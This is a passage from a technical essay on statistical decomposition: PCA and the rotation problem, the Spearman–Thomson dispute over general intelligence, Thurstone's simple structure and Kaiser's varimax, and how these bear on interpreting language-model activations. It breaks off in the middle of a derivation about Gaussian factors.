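# Decomposing High-Dimensional Systems into Interpretable Components: Precedents from Neuroscience and Statistics

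## What it means to split a signal into components

In statistics, decomposition means rewriting many simultaneous measurements as a sum of a few simpler parts. A dozen school marks may reflect one or two abilities, and the activity of a hundred neurons may follow a handful of shared patterns. The psychologist Charles Spearman made an early and famous attempt to decompose school marks in 1904. Neuroscientists later applied related methods to brain recordings, and computer scientists applied them to artificial neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, the most common of these methods, to the internal states of a small network while it processed sentences word by word.

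Nobody can take in thousands of numbers at once, and a single number often means little. If a few components account for most of the numbers, and a person can name each one, people can reason about the system. But the mathematics guarantees neither condition, and a decomposition can fit its data perfectly even when its components correspond to nothing in the system that produced the data.

### A table and its parts

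The data are nearly always a table with one row per observation and one column per measured variable. For a psychologist, the rows are pupils and the columns are tests. For a neuroscientist, they are moments and neurons. For someone studying a language model, they are tokens (words or pieces of words) and units of the network. Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per column. "High-dimensional" means that there are many columns.

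*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) gives an example from elementary physics in which three cameras film a ball bobbing on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so every instant produces a vector of six numbers. Ten minutes of film at 120 frames a second produces 72,000 such vectors. The ball moves only along a line, so one number per instant would have been enough if the experimenters had known where to point a camera.

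This kind of redundancy shows up as correlation between columns. The variance of a column is the average squared deviation of its values from their mean. The covariance of two columns is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. Dividing the covariance by the square roots of both variances gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the units of measurement. Strongly correlated columns carry much of the same information.

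The linear component model turns this observation into an equation. For any cell of the table,

measurement ≈ column mean + (score₁ × loading₁) + (score₂ × loading₂) + …

with one product for each component. The score belongs to the row and records how strongly the component is present on that occasion. The loading belongs to the column: it is the weight with which the component contributes to that variable, and it stays the same on every occasion. In matrix form, once the column means are gone, the model is X ≈ SL, where X is the table, S holds the scores and L the loadings. For the ball on the spring, 432,000 recorded numbers shrink to 72,000 scores, six loadings and six means.

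Linear decomposition is restrictive because it can combine components only by adding them. Shlens's counterexample is a person riding a Ferris wheel. One number, the angle of the wheel, completely determines the rider's position, but the path is a circle, which no single straight axis can describe.

### Principal component analysis

Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933 laid the foundations of principal component analysis, usually shortened to PCA. If the rows of the table form a cloud of points, the method runs as follows:

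1. Subtract each column's mean, so that the cloud sits around zero.
2. Find the direction through the centre along which the points have the largest variance. This direction, written as a list of weights of total squared length 1, gives the loadings of the first component.
3. Among all directions at right angles to the first, find the one with the largest remaining variance. Repeat for as many components as there are columns.
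4. Keep the first few. Each row's position along a kept direction is its score.

The directions of greatest variance can be computed directly, without a search. Let C be the table of all covariances between columns. The variance along a direction a of length 1 is aᵀCa, and maximising it with the length fixed gives the equation Ca = λa. The solutions are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning, and each λ is the variance along its direction.

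For any given number of components, principal component analysis rebuilds the table with the smallest total squared error that any set of straight axes can achieve. But it chooses those axes only by variance, which depends on the units. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) point out this dependence in *Principal component analysis*. Switching one column from metres to millimetres multiplies its variance by a million, which is enough to pull the first component towards that column. Analysts therefore often rescale every column to the same variance first.

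People assign meaning to the components afterwards, by inspecting the loadings. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, with nine measurements of each. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and the second for 16.7%. All nine loadings on the first have the same sign, so they interpret it as overall size. On the second, the loadings for the three length measurements have one sign and those for the six height and width measurements have the other, so they interpret it as an aspect of shape. These names are sensible, but they apply only to these particular axes, and other axes could have been chosen.

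### The same marks on two sets of axes

Suppose four pupils sit four tests, with these marks:

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 13 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Ben | 11 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Cara | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Dan | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The two language tests and two mathematics tests each have a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, so the total variance is 20. The language tests correlate perfectly with each other, as do the mathematics tests, and the correlation between any language test and any mathematics test is 0.6.

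In PCA, the first component loads equally on all four tests and has a variance of 16. The second contrasts mathematics with language and has a variance of 4. Together they account for all the variance. The middle columns of the next table show these components, and the two right-hand columns show the result of rotating both axes by 45 degrees within their plane.

| | General level | Mathematics over language | Language | Mathematics |
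|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's score | 4 | −2 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Ben's score | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Cara's score | −4 | −2 | −1.41 | −4.24 |
| Dan's score | −4 | 2 | −4.24 | −1.41 |
| Loading, vocabulary and reading | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Loading, arithmetic and geometry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |

Both sets of axes give Ann the same vocabulary mark. On the original axes it is 10 + (4 × 0.5) + (−2 × −0.5) = 13. On the rotated axes it is 10 + (4.24 × 0.71) + (1.41 × 0), which is also 13 without the rounding (4.24 is 6/√2 and 0.71 is 1/√2). Her arithmetic mark is 11 both ways, and the other cells agree too. They must agree because a rotation R followed by its reverse Rᵀ changes nothing. So SL = (SR)(RᵀL), and the opposite rotation of the loadings cancels the rotation of the scores. This holds for any angle, so there are infinitely many equally exact descriptions.

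The two pairs of axes describe the pupils differently, though. On the first pair, Ann has a good deal of general ability and a leaning towards language. The second pair has no axis for general ability, only axes for two separate skills, and she has a lot of one skill and some of the other. This is the rotation problem, in which many sets of axes describe the same data equally well, so we cannot choose between them by fit alone.

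PCA returns a definite answer, barring ties between variances, but only because it adds conditions unrelated to fit. The first axis must take as much variance as possible, and later axes must be perpendicular to it, which also makes the scores uncorrelated. After the rotation, the variances are 10 and 10 instead of 16 and 4, with the same total. As Jolliffe and Cadima put it, rotation gives up only the successive maximisation. The language and mathematics scores now correlate at 0.6. PCA scores cannot be correlated, but there is no reason why two real skills should be uncorrelated across pupils.

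The original columns have no special status either. Shlens notes that a camera records a ball at (2, 2), rather than at a distance of 2√2 along a diagonal, only because of how the camera is positioned. The marks determine the plane in which both pairs of axes lie, but choosing axes within that plane requires a further principle, such as L. L. Thurstone's preference for rotations in which each test loads on few components.

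### Activations

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. For a given input, each unit outputs a number called its activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector. Researchers can run a language model on a large body of text and record one layer's vector at every token. This produces an ordinary data table with thousands of columns, one for each unit, and a row for each token, so they can add rows by running the model on more text.

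People want to decompose this table because engineers specify how a network learns, not what it learns. Reading the columns one at a time often fails because, as Barez and colleagues explain, single units frequently respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Neuroscientists had already met a similar difficulty, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that the two fields share a problem and should share tools. Many researchers now look for directions in the space of activations instead of studying single units. They treat each activation vector as approximately a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength that varies with the input. This is the linear component model under other names. Barez and colleagues regard this model as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

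The rotation problem is also more severe here. In some layers, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the units' axes from other directions. Other parts of a network have no such function. The main example is the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer (the design behind most current language models) adds its output. Rotating that whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the computation unchanged.

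Variance is a poor guide to importance in these tables. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input. The easy property was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network reported both correctly on every held-out test example. In the layer just before the output, however, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top principal components shows clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first, so it depends partly on the order of learning.

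This is a problem for PCA, and ignoring variance doesn't solve it. The network has two outputs, so all but two dimensions of that layer ultimately don't affect what it does, and a method that weighted every dimension equally would mostly pick up noise. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) speculate that brains may have the same bias, in which case a model that explains most of the variance in a recording may have explained only the simple part. Newer methods for networks, such as sparse autoencoders, replace the variance criterion with a preference for few active components at a time.

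### Four questions to ask of any decomposition

Different sets of axes can fit the data equally well, so an analyst has to add an assumption to choose among them, for example that the components are statistically independent or that only a few are active at once. Components are identifiable when the data and the assumption together determine them uniquely, apart from their order, sign and scale. Identifiability is a mathematical property, so it can hold even when the assumption is false of the pupils or neurons being studied.

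Keeping another principal component never increases the error, so error alone can't determine how many to keep. A common rule is to keep enough components to cover 70% of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call subjective. Such a rule has little to do with whether the components are meaningful, as their second example shows. In winter air-pressure records from 1,008 grid points across the Northern Hemisphere, the first component covers only 21% of the variance, yet it is the Arctic Oscillation, a pattern meteorologists know well. The number of components kept also affects the results of rotation, because adding just one more can make the rotated components look quite different.

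PCA produces a ranked list of components from any table of data, even one with no structure. In a table of independent random numbers with 200 rows and 100 columns, the first component will have nearly three times the average variance. A fair test of whether components could have appeared by chance needs surrogate data, which are artificial data that keep the simple statistics of the recording but lack the structure being tested. If the analysis gives the same result on the surrogates, that result is not evidence for the structure.

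A further question is whether the system uses these components. The neuroscientist Mark Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to summarise recordings, from a strong one, that the reduced dimensions show how the brain computes. He shows that seemingly harmless choices in the analysis can make either appear true. Better evidence comes from removing a component to see whether the behaviour disappears, or activating it alone to see whether the behaviour follows. But Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers intervene on components they have already found, usually with tools like PCA, so a successful test confirms those components but does not show how many others matter. A strong intervention on one component can also mask the effects of the others and make it look like the only cause. Such experiments are easy to run on an artificial network,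 but psychologists cannot switch off one ability in a pupil and repeat the examination. The first great dispute over a component, Spearman's general intelligence, therefore had to rely largely on correlations.

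## Spearman's general intelligence and Thomson's dice

Charles Spearman set out to learn whether people who seem intelligent also have sharper senses. Earlier experimenters had mostly found a weak relation or none, and in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) he blamed their methods. He tested 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. The results led him to a broader claim, that one general factor is involved in all intellectual work.

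### The pupils and their correlations

Spearman tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, one at a time, at his house. He measured the smallest differences in pitch, shade and weight that each child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. He also collected three rankings of the children's intelligence, one for cleverness at school and two, from the oldest pupils, for common sense outside it. The nine correlations between the three sensory measures and the three rankings were all positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25.

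The results from Spearman's other groups were less clear. Among the next 36 children, finer hearing correlated with class standing at −0.25, which became 0.41 only after he corrected for age and measurement error. At a preparatory school, 23 boys compared shades and weights in a hurried session, and their results correlated with school rank at just 0.13 and 0.12.

The best data came from a pitch test on 33 boys at the same preparatory school. Spearman had their examination places in four subjects, which he adjusted for age. Because music lessons sharpen the ear, he then kept only the 22 boys who took them, and added a ranking of their musical ability. Spearman gives these correlations:

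| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

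All the correlations are positive, and they fall or stay level as one reads to the right or down, except that mathematics correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. One odd consequence is that musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with the ability to tell two notes apart (0.40).

He also argued that the true relations were stronger than these figures, because errors of measurement weaken a correlation. To correct for this, he divided the correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. In the village, the correlation was 0.38 between the intelligence rankings and the senses, 0.55 among the rankings, and 0.25 among the senses. The corrected value is 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. A similar calculation for the preparatory school also gave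 about 1. Spearman took this to mean that what the intelligence rankings had in common was the same as what the senses had in common.

From this he drew his general law that even slightly dissimilar tasks correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which psychologists came to call g. Spearman left its nature for later work, and the words in brackets allow for more than one cause.

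### The tetrad condition

Spearman's idea grew into factor analysis. Unlike principal component analysis, his model accounts only for the correlations and leaves each test a remainder of its own. Put every test on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. A pupil's mark on test a is then

z_a = λ_a g + s_a

where g is the pupil's general ability, also with variance 1, and λ_a is the loading of test a. The specific part s_a covers everything peculiar to that test, including error. It has no correlation with g or with the specific part of any other test.

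To get the correlation between tests a and b, multiply the two marks and average over pupils. Every product that contains a specific part averages to zero, which leaves r_ab = λ_a λ_b. For any four tests it follows that

r_ac × r_bd = λ_a λ_c λ_b λ_d = r_ad × r_bc

because both sides multiply the same four loadings. This is the tetrad condition. It also means that any two columns of the table stand in a constant ratio, apart from the empty diagonal, and this ratio produces the hierarchy. In later work Spearman calculated such differences throughout his tables as a test for g, as Tredoux (2025) explains in a reappraisal of the dispute that followed.

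If a, b, c and d are classics, English, pitch and music, the first product is 0.66 × 0.51 = 0.337 and the second is 0.63 × 0.54 = 0.340, so the two are nearly equal. The products match less closely for other sets of four. The largest gap in the table comes from French, English, mathematics and pitch, where the products are 0.67 × 0.45 = 0.30 and 0.65 × 0.64 = 0.42.

Even that gap means little in a sample of 22 boys. Spearman put the probable error of his correlations, which chance errors exceed half the time, at about 0.01 to 0.03, but the usual formula gives nearly 0.09 for the correlation between classics and music. The sample was too small for the gaps to be evidence against the one-factor model, and also too small to show that the condition held exactly.

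Unlike the pairs of axes in the previous section, a single common factor has no rotation problem if the one-factor model is right. Rotation needs at least two common axes, so with one factor only its sign and scale are undetermined. However, Spearman already knew of cases in which one factor was too few. Two Latin papers and two French papers shared only 74% of their common variance across the languages, so each pair also shared something specific to its language.

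Spearman also tested his reasoning on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman shot at a target made of numbered bands, both aiming at the same fixed series of numbers. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52. Between rounds, his hits correlated with each other at 0.74 and hers at 0.36. The corrected correlation, 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), is about 1, as expected. This was a good check of the correction, but it covered only a case with a common cause. Spearman did not build a case without one to see whether his method would find one anyway.

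### Ten tests made of dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to construct that case. By then both sides accepted that some factors affect only one test and that others, called group factors, affect several. They disagreed over whether another factor affected all the tests. Spearman had argued that group factors alone could not produce a hierarchy. Suppose nine tests fall into three separate groups, each with its own factor. Correlations are then high within a group and low outside it, so most pairs of columns in the correlation table are negatively correlated. Thomson, in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), pointed out that this argument assumes that the groups do not overlap. If one factor affects tests a, b and c and another affects c, d and e, the two groups overlap at test c.

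In Thomson's experiment, a "test" is a set of dice and the mark is their total. Two tests correlate if some of the same dice count towards both. All dice have the same variance, so the variance of a total is proportional to the number of dice in it, and the covariance of two totals is proportional to the number they share. Therefore

r = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

Thomson designed ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted in only one test, 33 counted in two, three or four, and three counted in five. Test d had 20 dice and test e had 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244.

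The expected correlations formed an excellent hierarchy. Thomson compared them with those from a second design that did have a general factor, 19 dice that counted in every test. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average. He estimated that an experimenter would need to test more than a thousand pupils to reduce the probable errors to that size.

Thomson and his students then threw all 145 dice once for each of 36 imaginary boys, added up the marks and calculated the correlations as if the boys had sat real tests. Spearman's criterion at the time compared columns of the correlation table. Under a single factor the columns are proportional, so the correlation between two columns should be 1 after a correction for sampling error. Four pairs of columns varied enough to qualify, and their corrected correlations were 1.04, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.11. A stricter version of the criterion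 gave an average of 1.01.

The dice correlations also roughly satisfy the tetrad condition. For tests a, b, c and d, the two products were 0.703 × 0.679 = 0.477 and 0.708 × 0.732 = 0.518. The 0.04 difference is smaller than many in Spearman's own table.

Spearman had proved that a general factor produces a hierarchy, and had then inferred a general factor from a hierarchy. Thomson's dice refute that inference by counterexample, but they do not show what causes the correlations between real pupils' marks. Thomson warned readers against concluding that "General Ability is a fiction", and said the mathematics left its existence an open question. He wrote that there had to be group factors, a general factor or both, because the tests did correlate.

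### How overlapping causes imitate a single one

A smaller design with four tests shows why this works. Each pair of tests shares exactly one die, and no die counts in more than two tests. Four tests make six pairs, so there are six shared dice, numbered 1 to 6 below. Each test also has some dice that count in no other test.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dice | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
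| Number of other dice | 1 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Total number of dice | 4 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Loading on one fitted factor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Every pair of tests shares one die, so the correlation between two tests is 1 divided by the square root of the product of their totals. A and C correlate at 1/√(4 × 9) = 1/6, and B and D at 1/√(4 × 16) = 1/8, so the product of these correlations is 1/48. The other two ways of pairing the tests give the same product, 1/8 × 1/6 for A with D and B with C, and 1/4 × 1/12 for A with B and C with D. The tetrad condition therefore holds, and a single factor with the loadings in the bottom row reproduces every correlation exactly.

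The one-factor model requires only that each correlation be a product of two numbers, one for each test. A cause common to all the tests produces correlations of this form, but so does any arrangement in which the overlap between two tests depends only on how much each draws from the common pool. Here the extra dice reduce a test's correlations with all the others by the same proportion, which is indistinguishable from a lower loading.

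An analyst could still estimate each person's score on the fitted factor from a weighted total of the four marks. The estimate would blend all 27 dice. It would also help predict a fifth test that used some of the same dice, so successful prediction does not show that the factor is a single cause.

### Spearman's answer and the bonds model

Both designs are contrived, and Spearman objected to Thomson's on that ground. In a closing note to his paper, Thomson replied to Spearman's remarks about prearranged cards and coins. He agreed that the arrangement was not random, but thought this irrelevant. Many such arrangements would satisfy Spearman's criterion, so an experimenter who had only the correlations could not know whether one of them had produced the marks.

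In later versions Thomson let chance arrange the overlap. He supposed that the mind contains a large number N of small elements, which he called bonds and never tied to anything physical. A test draws on each bond with a fixed probability p, its "richness". Tredoux sets out the algebra. Two tests with richness p₁ and p₂ use about p₁N and p₂N bonds, and share about p₁p₂N. Their expected correlation is therefore

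p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

which is once more a product of one number for each test. With 100 bonds and tests that draw on 50 and 20 of them, the expected overlap is 10 and the correlation is 10/√(50 × 20), about 0.32. No one has to arrange anything by hand, and the expected tetrad differences are zero.

Spearman replied in 1927 that such a model leaves no room for differences between people, because he assumed everyone would have the same stock of bonds. Thomson denied this. One of Spearman's supporters, J. C. M. Garnett, had argued in 1920 that anyone can rewrite a factor theory in terms of other variables by changing the coordinates. That is true, but it doesn't show that Spearman's coordinates are the ones the mind uses.

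The bonds model then attracted little attention until Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary showed how to fit it to test scores. They concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model, although the two offer "radically different interpretations of how the brain works". They also found that Spearman was mistaken about individual differences, because the bonds model does not require people to have equal numbers of bonds. A person's score in the bonds model measures the capacity of the brain, which is analogous but not equivalent to g.

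Tredoux is much more critical. He argues that because any bond can help with any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson merely replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs". He also rejects Thomson's repeated claim that chance alone explains the hierarchy, because the expected correlations depend on the richness of the tests, which Thomson set by assumption and which plays the same role as Spearman's loadings. Tredoux adds that the model doesn't explain how a mind would pick its bonds or combine their contributions.

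This criticism is fair to the later model and to the stronger claims Thomson later made for it, but it does not apply to the dice of 1916, because no die there could count in more than half of the tests. Even in the random version, a bond available to every test is rarely used by every test. If ten tests each draw on a fifth of the bonds, only about one bond in ten million will take part in all ten. Whether to call such a collection "general ability" is partly a matter of words, but looking for a single mental quantity in a brain would be different from looking for a great many partly shared ones.

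More data of the same kind would not distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi tentatively suggests a way to do so. If there are fewer factors than tests, pupils' expected marks must lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are factors, whereas a large number of bonds imposes no such limit. This works only if the part of each mark specific to that test is noise. If it includes a lasting ability, such as a gift for Latin, retesting would not average it out, and expected marks would occupy more dimensions than there are factors under Spearman's model too.

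### Whether g is a real thing

Psychologists still disagree about what a fitted factor is. Most treat g as a real attribute that varies between people and causes their performance on tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains the alternative, which is to treat g as a consequence of that performance, just as an average is a consequence of the numbers that go into it. On either view, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests and predicts school results, income and health.

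Those predictions show that g is useful, but g can be useful under the bonds model too. The two accounts differ over what would happen with purer tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive correlations in the bonds model as essentially an artefact of measurement, because they would vanish if each test could tap only the process it was meant for. Nobody seems able to make such tests, so it is hard to use this difference to choose between the accounts. Thomson himself wrote in his obituary of Spearman that there was probably a general factor, but in 1950 he thought that factors might be no more real than a cost-of-living index.

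Spearman's original model, in which tests share only one common factor, failed on larger and more varied sets of tests. These sets violated the tetrad condition, and psychologists needed several common factors to fit them, which led to the rotation problem.

### The same ambiguity in activations

People who decompose a neural network's activations make an inference like Spearman's when they find that many units rise and fall together, fit one component to them and name it. Suppose a component is strong whenever a language model reads a contract. The network may compute a single variable for legal text that feeds all of these units. Or it may respond separately to formal vocabulary, numbered clauses and long sentences, which usually occur together and each affect some of the units. If the overlaps have the right proportions, one component fits equally well in both cases, and "legal text" is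 just as natural a name for it.

Changing the suspected causes one at a time is a better test of whether the component has one cause or several than removing the component. Removal subtracts the common pattern from all the units at once, whatever produced it, and the model may well get worse at contracts in either case. If Thomson had thrown one shared die again, the marks could have changed in at most five of the ten tests, while a change in a true general factor would have affected all ten. Similarly, a researcher can give a network numbered clauses in casual language, or a formal letter with no clauses, and see whether all the units' activations still rise and fall together.

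## Thurstone's rotation to simple structure

L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thought both sides in the dispute over g had misread the tetrad condition. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) complained that researchers usually satisfied the condition by choosing tests with only one thing in common, or by throwing out the tests that broke it. When it failed anyway, Spearman's supporters blamed the tests and his opponents concluded that there was no g. Thurstone concluded instead that the tests had more than one common factor, and he proposed determining the number from each set of data.

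### Communality and rank

With several common factors, a pupil's mark on test a, in standard units, becomes

z_a = λ_a1 f₁ + λ_a2 f₂ + … + λ_am f_m + u_a

where f₁ to f_m are the common factors and u_a is the specific part, as in Spearman's model. If the factors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the correlation between tests a and b is

r_ab = λ_a1 λ_b1 + λ_a2 λ_b2 + … + λ_am λ_bm

with one product for each factor.

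A test correlates with itself at 1, but the common factors account for only part of its variance, λ_a1² + … + λ_am², which Thurstone called the communality. The rest comes from the specific part, so Thurstone replaced the ones on the diagonal of the correlation table with communalities. These are unknown at the start, so the analyst has to estimate them along with the loadings.

The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. Thurstone's theorem is that the rank of the correlation table, with communalities on its diagonal, equals the smallest number of uncorrelated common factors that can reproduce the correlations exactly. For the four pupils in the first section, both language tests have the row 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6 and both mathematics tests have 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1. The communalities are 1 because these tests have no specific part. The two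 distinct rows are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. If the rank is 1, all rows are proportional, which is the tetrad condition, so Spearman's model is the special case of one factor.

The rank is the number of factors needed to describe the correlations, which may be smaller than the number of causes. The four dice tests in the previous section had six shared dice, but one factor reproduced their correlations, so their table has rank 1. Sampling error gives nearly every real table full rank, so analysts stop adding factors when the leftover correlations are about as small as chance would make them.

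### Sixty adjectives

Thurstone tried the method on descriptions of personality. He gave 1,300 people a list of 60 adjectives and a synonym for each, and asked them to think of someone they knew well and underline every adjective they might use to describe that person. He then calculated a tetrachoric correlation for each of the 1,770 pairs among the 60 adjectives. Tetrachoric correlations estimate from yes-or-no answers how strongly two underlying quantities are related.

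Thurstone found that five factors, fewer than he had expected, were enough to account for the correlations. The differences between the observed correlations and those rebuilt from the factors had a standard deviation of 0.069, only slightly more than sampling error would produce (the average standard error in a sample of thirty coefficients was 0.052).

Thurstone used the synonyms to estimate each adjective's reliability, then subtracted the communality to find how much reliable variance the five factors missed. For "talented" the difference was nearly 0.60, presumably because little else on the list concerned intellectual ability. The results also depended on the raters. The largest cluster consisted of insults, because people who called an acquaintance haughty also tended to call them sarcastic, grasping and cynical. Thurstone took this as a sign that we are not objective about people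 we dislike, so at least some of the structure came from the raters rather than the people they described.

Thurstone did not name the five factors. He had established how many there were, but this did not tell him which five.

### Axes as a convention

Thurstone represented each test or trait as an arrow from a common centre. For perfectly reliable tests with no specific part, the correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so the arrows point the same way when the correlation is 1 and are at right angles when it is 0. The correlations determine the angles between the arrows, but not where to draw the axes. Thurstone compared this to physics, where we may describe an acceleration by one force or by three forces along the x, y and z axes. He wrote that the choice is "entirely a matter of convenience for us".

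This affected the argument about general intelligence, or g. William Brown had offered twenty tests in support of Spearman, and a colleague had computed about fifteen thousand tetrad differences for them. Thurstone needed two factors to account for the tests, which formed a verbal cluster and a perceptual cluster. Brown interpreted the perceptual cluster as g and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat the remainder as a special perceptual factor.

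Thurstone dealt with this in 1934 by defining abilities by clusters of tests, because the angles between clusters stay the same however the axes turn. But the clusters depend on which tests the psychologist chose, and Thurstone acknowledged that a set of tests might need several factors without forming any clusters. He hoped that researchers would eventually find the axes that corresponded to independent genetic elements. In the meantime, he needed a rule that placed the axes without relying on clusters.

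### Simple structure

In books published in 1935 and 1947, Thurstone proposed rotating the axes until the table of loadings contained as many zeros as possible, a result he called simple structure. The reasoning is psychological, since a test of arithmetic may draw on several abilities but is unlikely to draw on all of them. He later recalled that this idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Rohe and Zeng (2023) quote this remark in their defence of rotation in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*.

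The four tests from the first section show what the rule does and why Thurstone came to allow correlated factors. The language tests correlate with the mathematics tests at 0.6, so the two pairs of arrows are 53 degrees apart. The table gives the loadings on three sets of axes, with every factor scaled to variance 1.

| | General | Contrast | First rotated | Second rotated | Language, oblique | Mathematics, oblique |
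|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reading | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Arithmetic and geometry | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation between the two factors | 0 | | 0 | | 0.6 | |

Rotating the first pair of axes by 45 degrees brings them nearer to the two groups of tests, but perpendicular axes cannot pass through both groups, whose arrows are 53 degrees apart, so small loadings remain where we want zeros. Oblique axes, which need not be perpendicular, can pass through both groups. This makes the loadings exactly 1 and 0, and the relation between language and mathematics appears as a correlation between the factors. The rotated axes in the first section had exact zeros for the same reason, since the scores on them also correlated at 0.6.

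Thurstone found this pattern in nine tests that W. P. Alexander had given in Glasgow. They formed a verbal cluster and a cluster of practical performance tests, with less than a right angle between them. Because all mental tests correlate positively, Thurstone expected the abilities behind them to do so too. Correlated factors also allow for Spearman's general factor, which one can look for at a second level by analysing the correlations between the factors.

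The disadvantage of oblique axes is that it takes more zeros to fix them. With m factors, an orthogonal rotation has m(m − 1)/2 free angles, while oblique axes have twice as many free numbers. Thurstone listed five conditions that he thought would probably make a simple structure unique. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, found an error in one of them. That condition required each factor to have zero loadings on at least m tests whose rows of loadings were linearly independent, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. But if all these rows have a zero in the same place, only m − 1 entries can vary, so at most m − 1 rows can be independent.

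Olav Reiersøl had modified the conditions to avoid this problem. In his version, the rows with a zero on a given factor must have rank m − 1, keep that rank if any one row is removed, and reach rank m if the row for any other test is added. If the communalities are settled, the axes are then unique if and only if no further group of tests has these properties. So zeros can fix the axes, but an analyst has to check that there are enough of them in the right places.

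### Varimax

Thurstone rotated axes by hand and by eye, which left room for disagreement about when to stop. In 1958 Henry Kaiser replaced this judgement with a formula, varimax, which is still the most popular way to rotate factors. For p tests and m factors, varimax is the orthogonal rotation that maximises

V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σₐ λₐⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σₐ λₐⱼ² )² ]

where a runs over the tests and j over the factors. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is high when a factor has a few large loadings and many near zero, and it is zero when all the loadings on the factor are the same size.

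In the table above, the squared loadings on the general factor are all 0.8 and those on the contrast are all 0.2, so V = 0. After the 45-degree rotation, each column has two squared loadings of 0.9 and two of 0.1. The variance within each column is 0.16, so V = 0.32, the highest value any orthogonal rotation can reach here.

A single point shows why fourth powers favour sparse axes. Suppose a point lies on a circle of radius 1, so that its coordinates satisfy x₁² + x₂² = 1. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not this sum, so squares cannot distinguish between rotations. For the fourth powers, however,

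x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = (x₁² + x₂²)² − 2x₁²x₂² = 1 − 2x₁²x₂²

For a point at distance 1 from the origin, x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ is largest when the point lies on an axis, where it equals 1. It falls to 0.625 when the point is 30 degrees from an axis and to 0.5 at 45 degrees. With many points, the sum of fourth powers is largest when the points far from the origin lie close to one axis or another. The second term in Kaiser's formula penalizes solutions in which one factor takes most of the variance.

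### Why Gaussian factors have no preferred axes

Kaiser's formula always gives an answer, but not necessarily a correct one. Anderson and Rubin explain that one can change the axes and adjust the scores to match without altering the data, as with the four pupils' marks. Requiring the factors to be uncorrelated with variance 1 rules out oblique axes but still allows every rotation.

If the factors are Gaussian, more data will not help. The joint density of two independent Gaussian factors is proportional to

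e^(−f₁²/2) × e^(−f₂²/2) = e^(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2)

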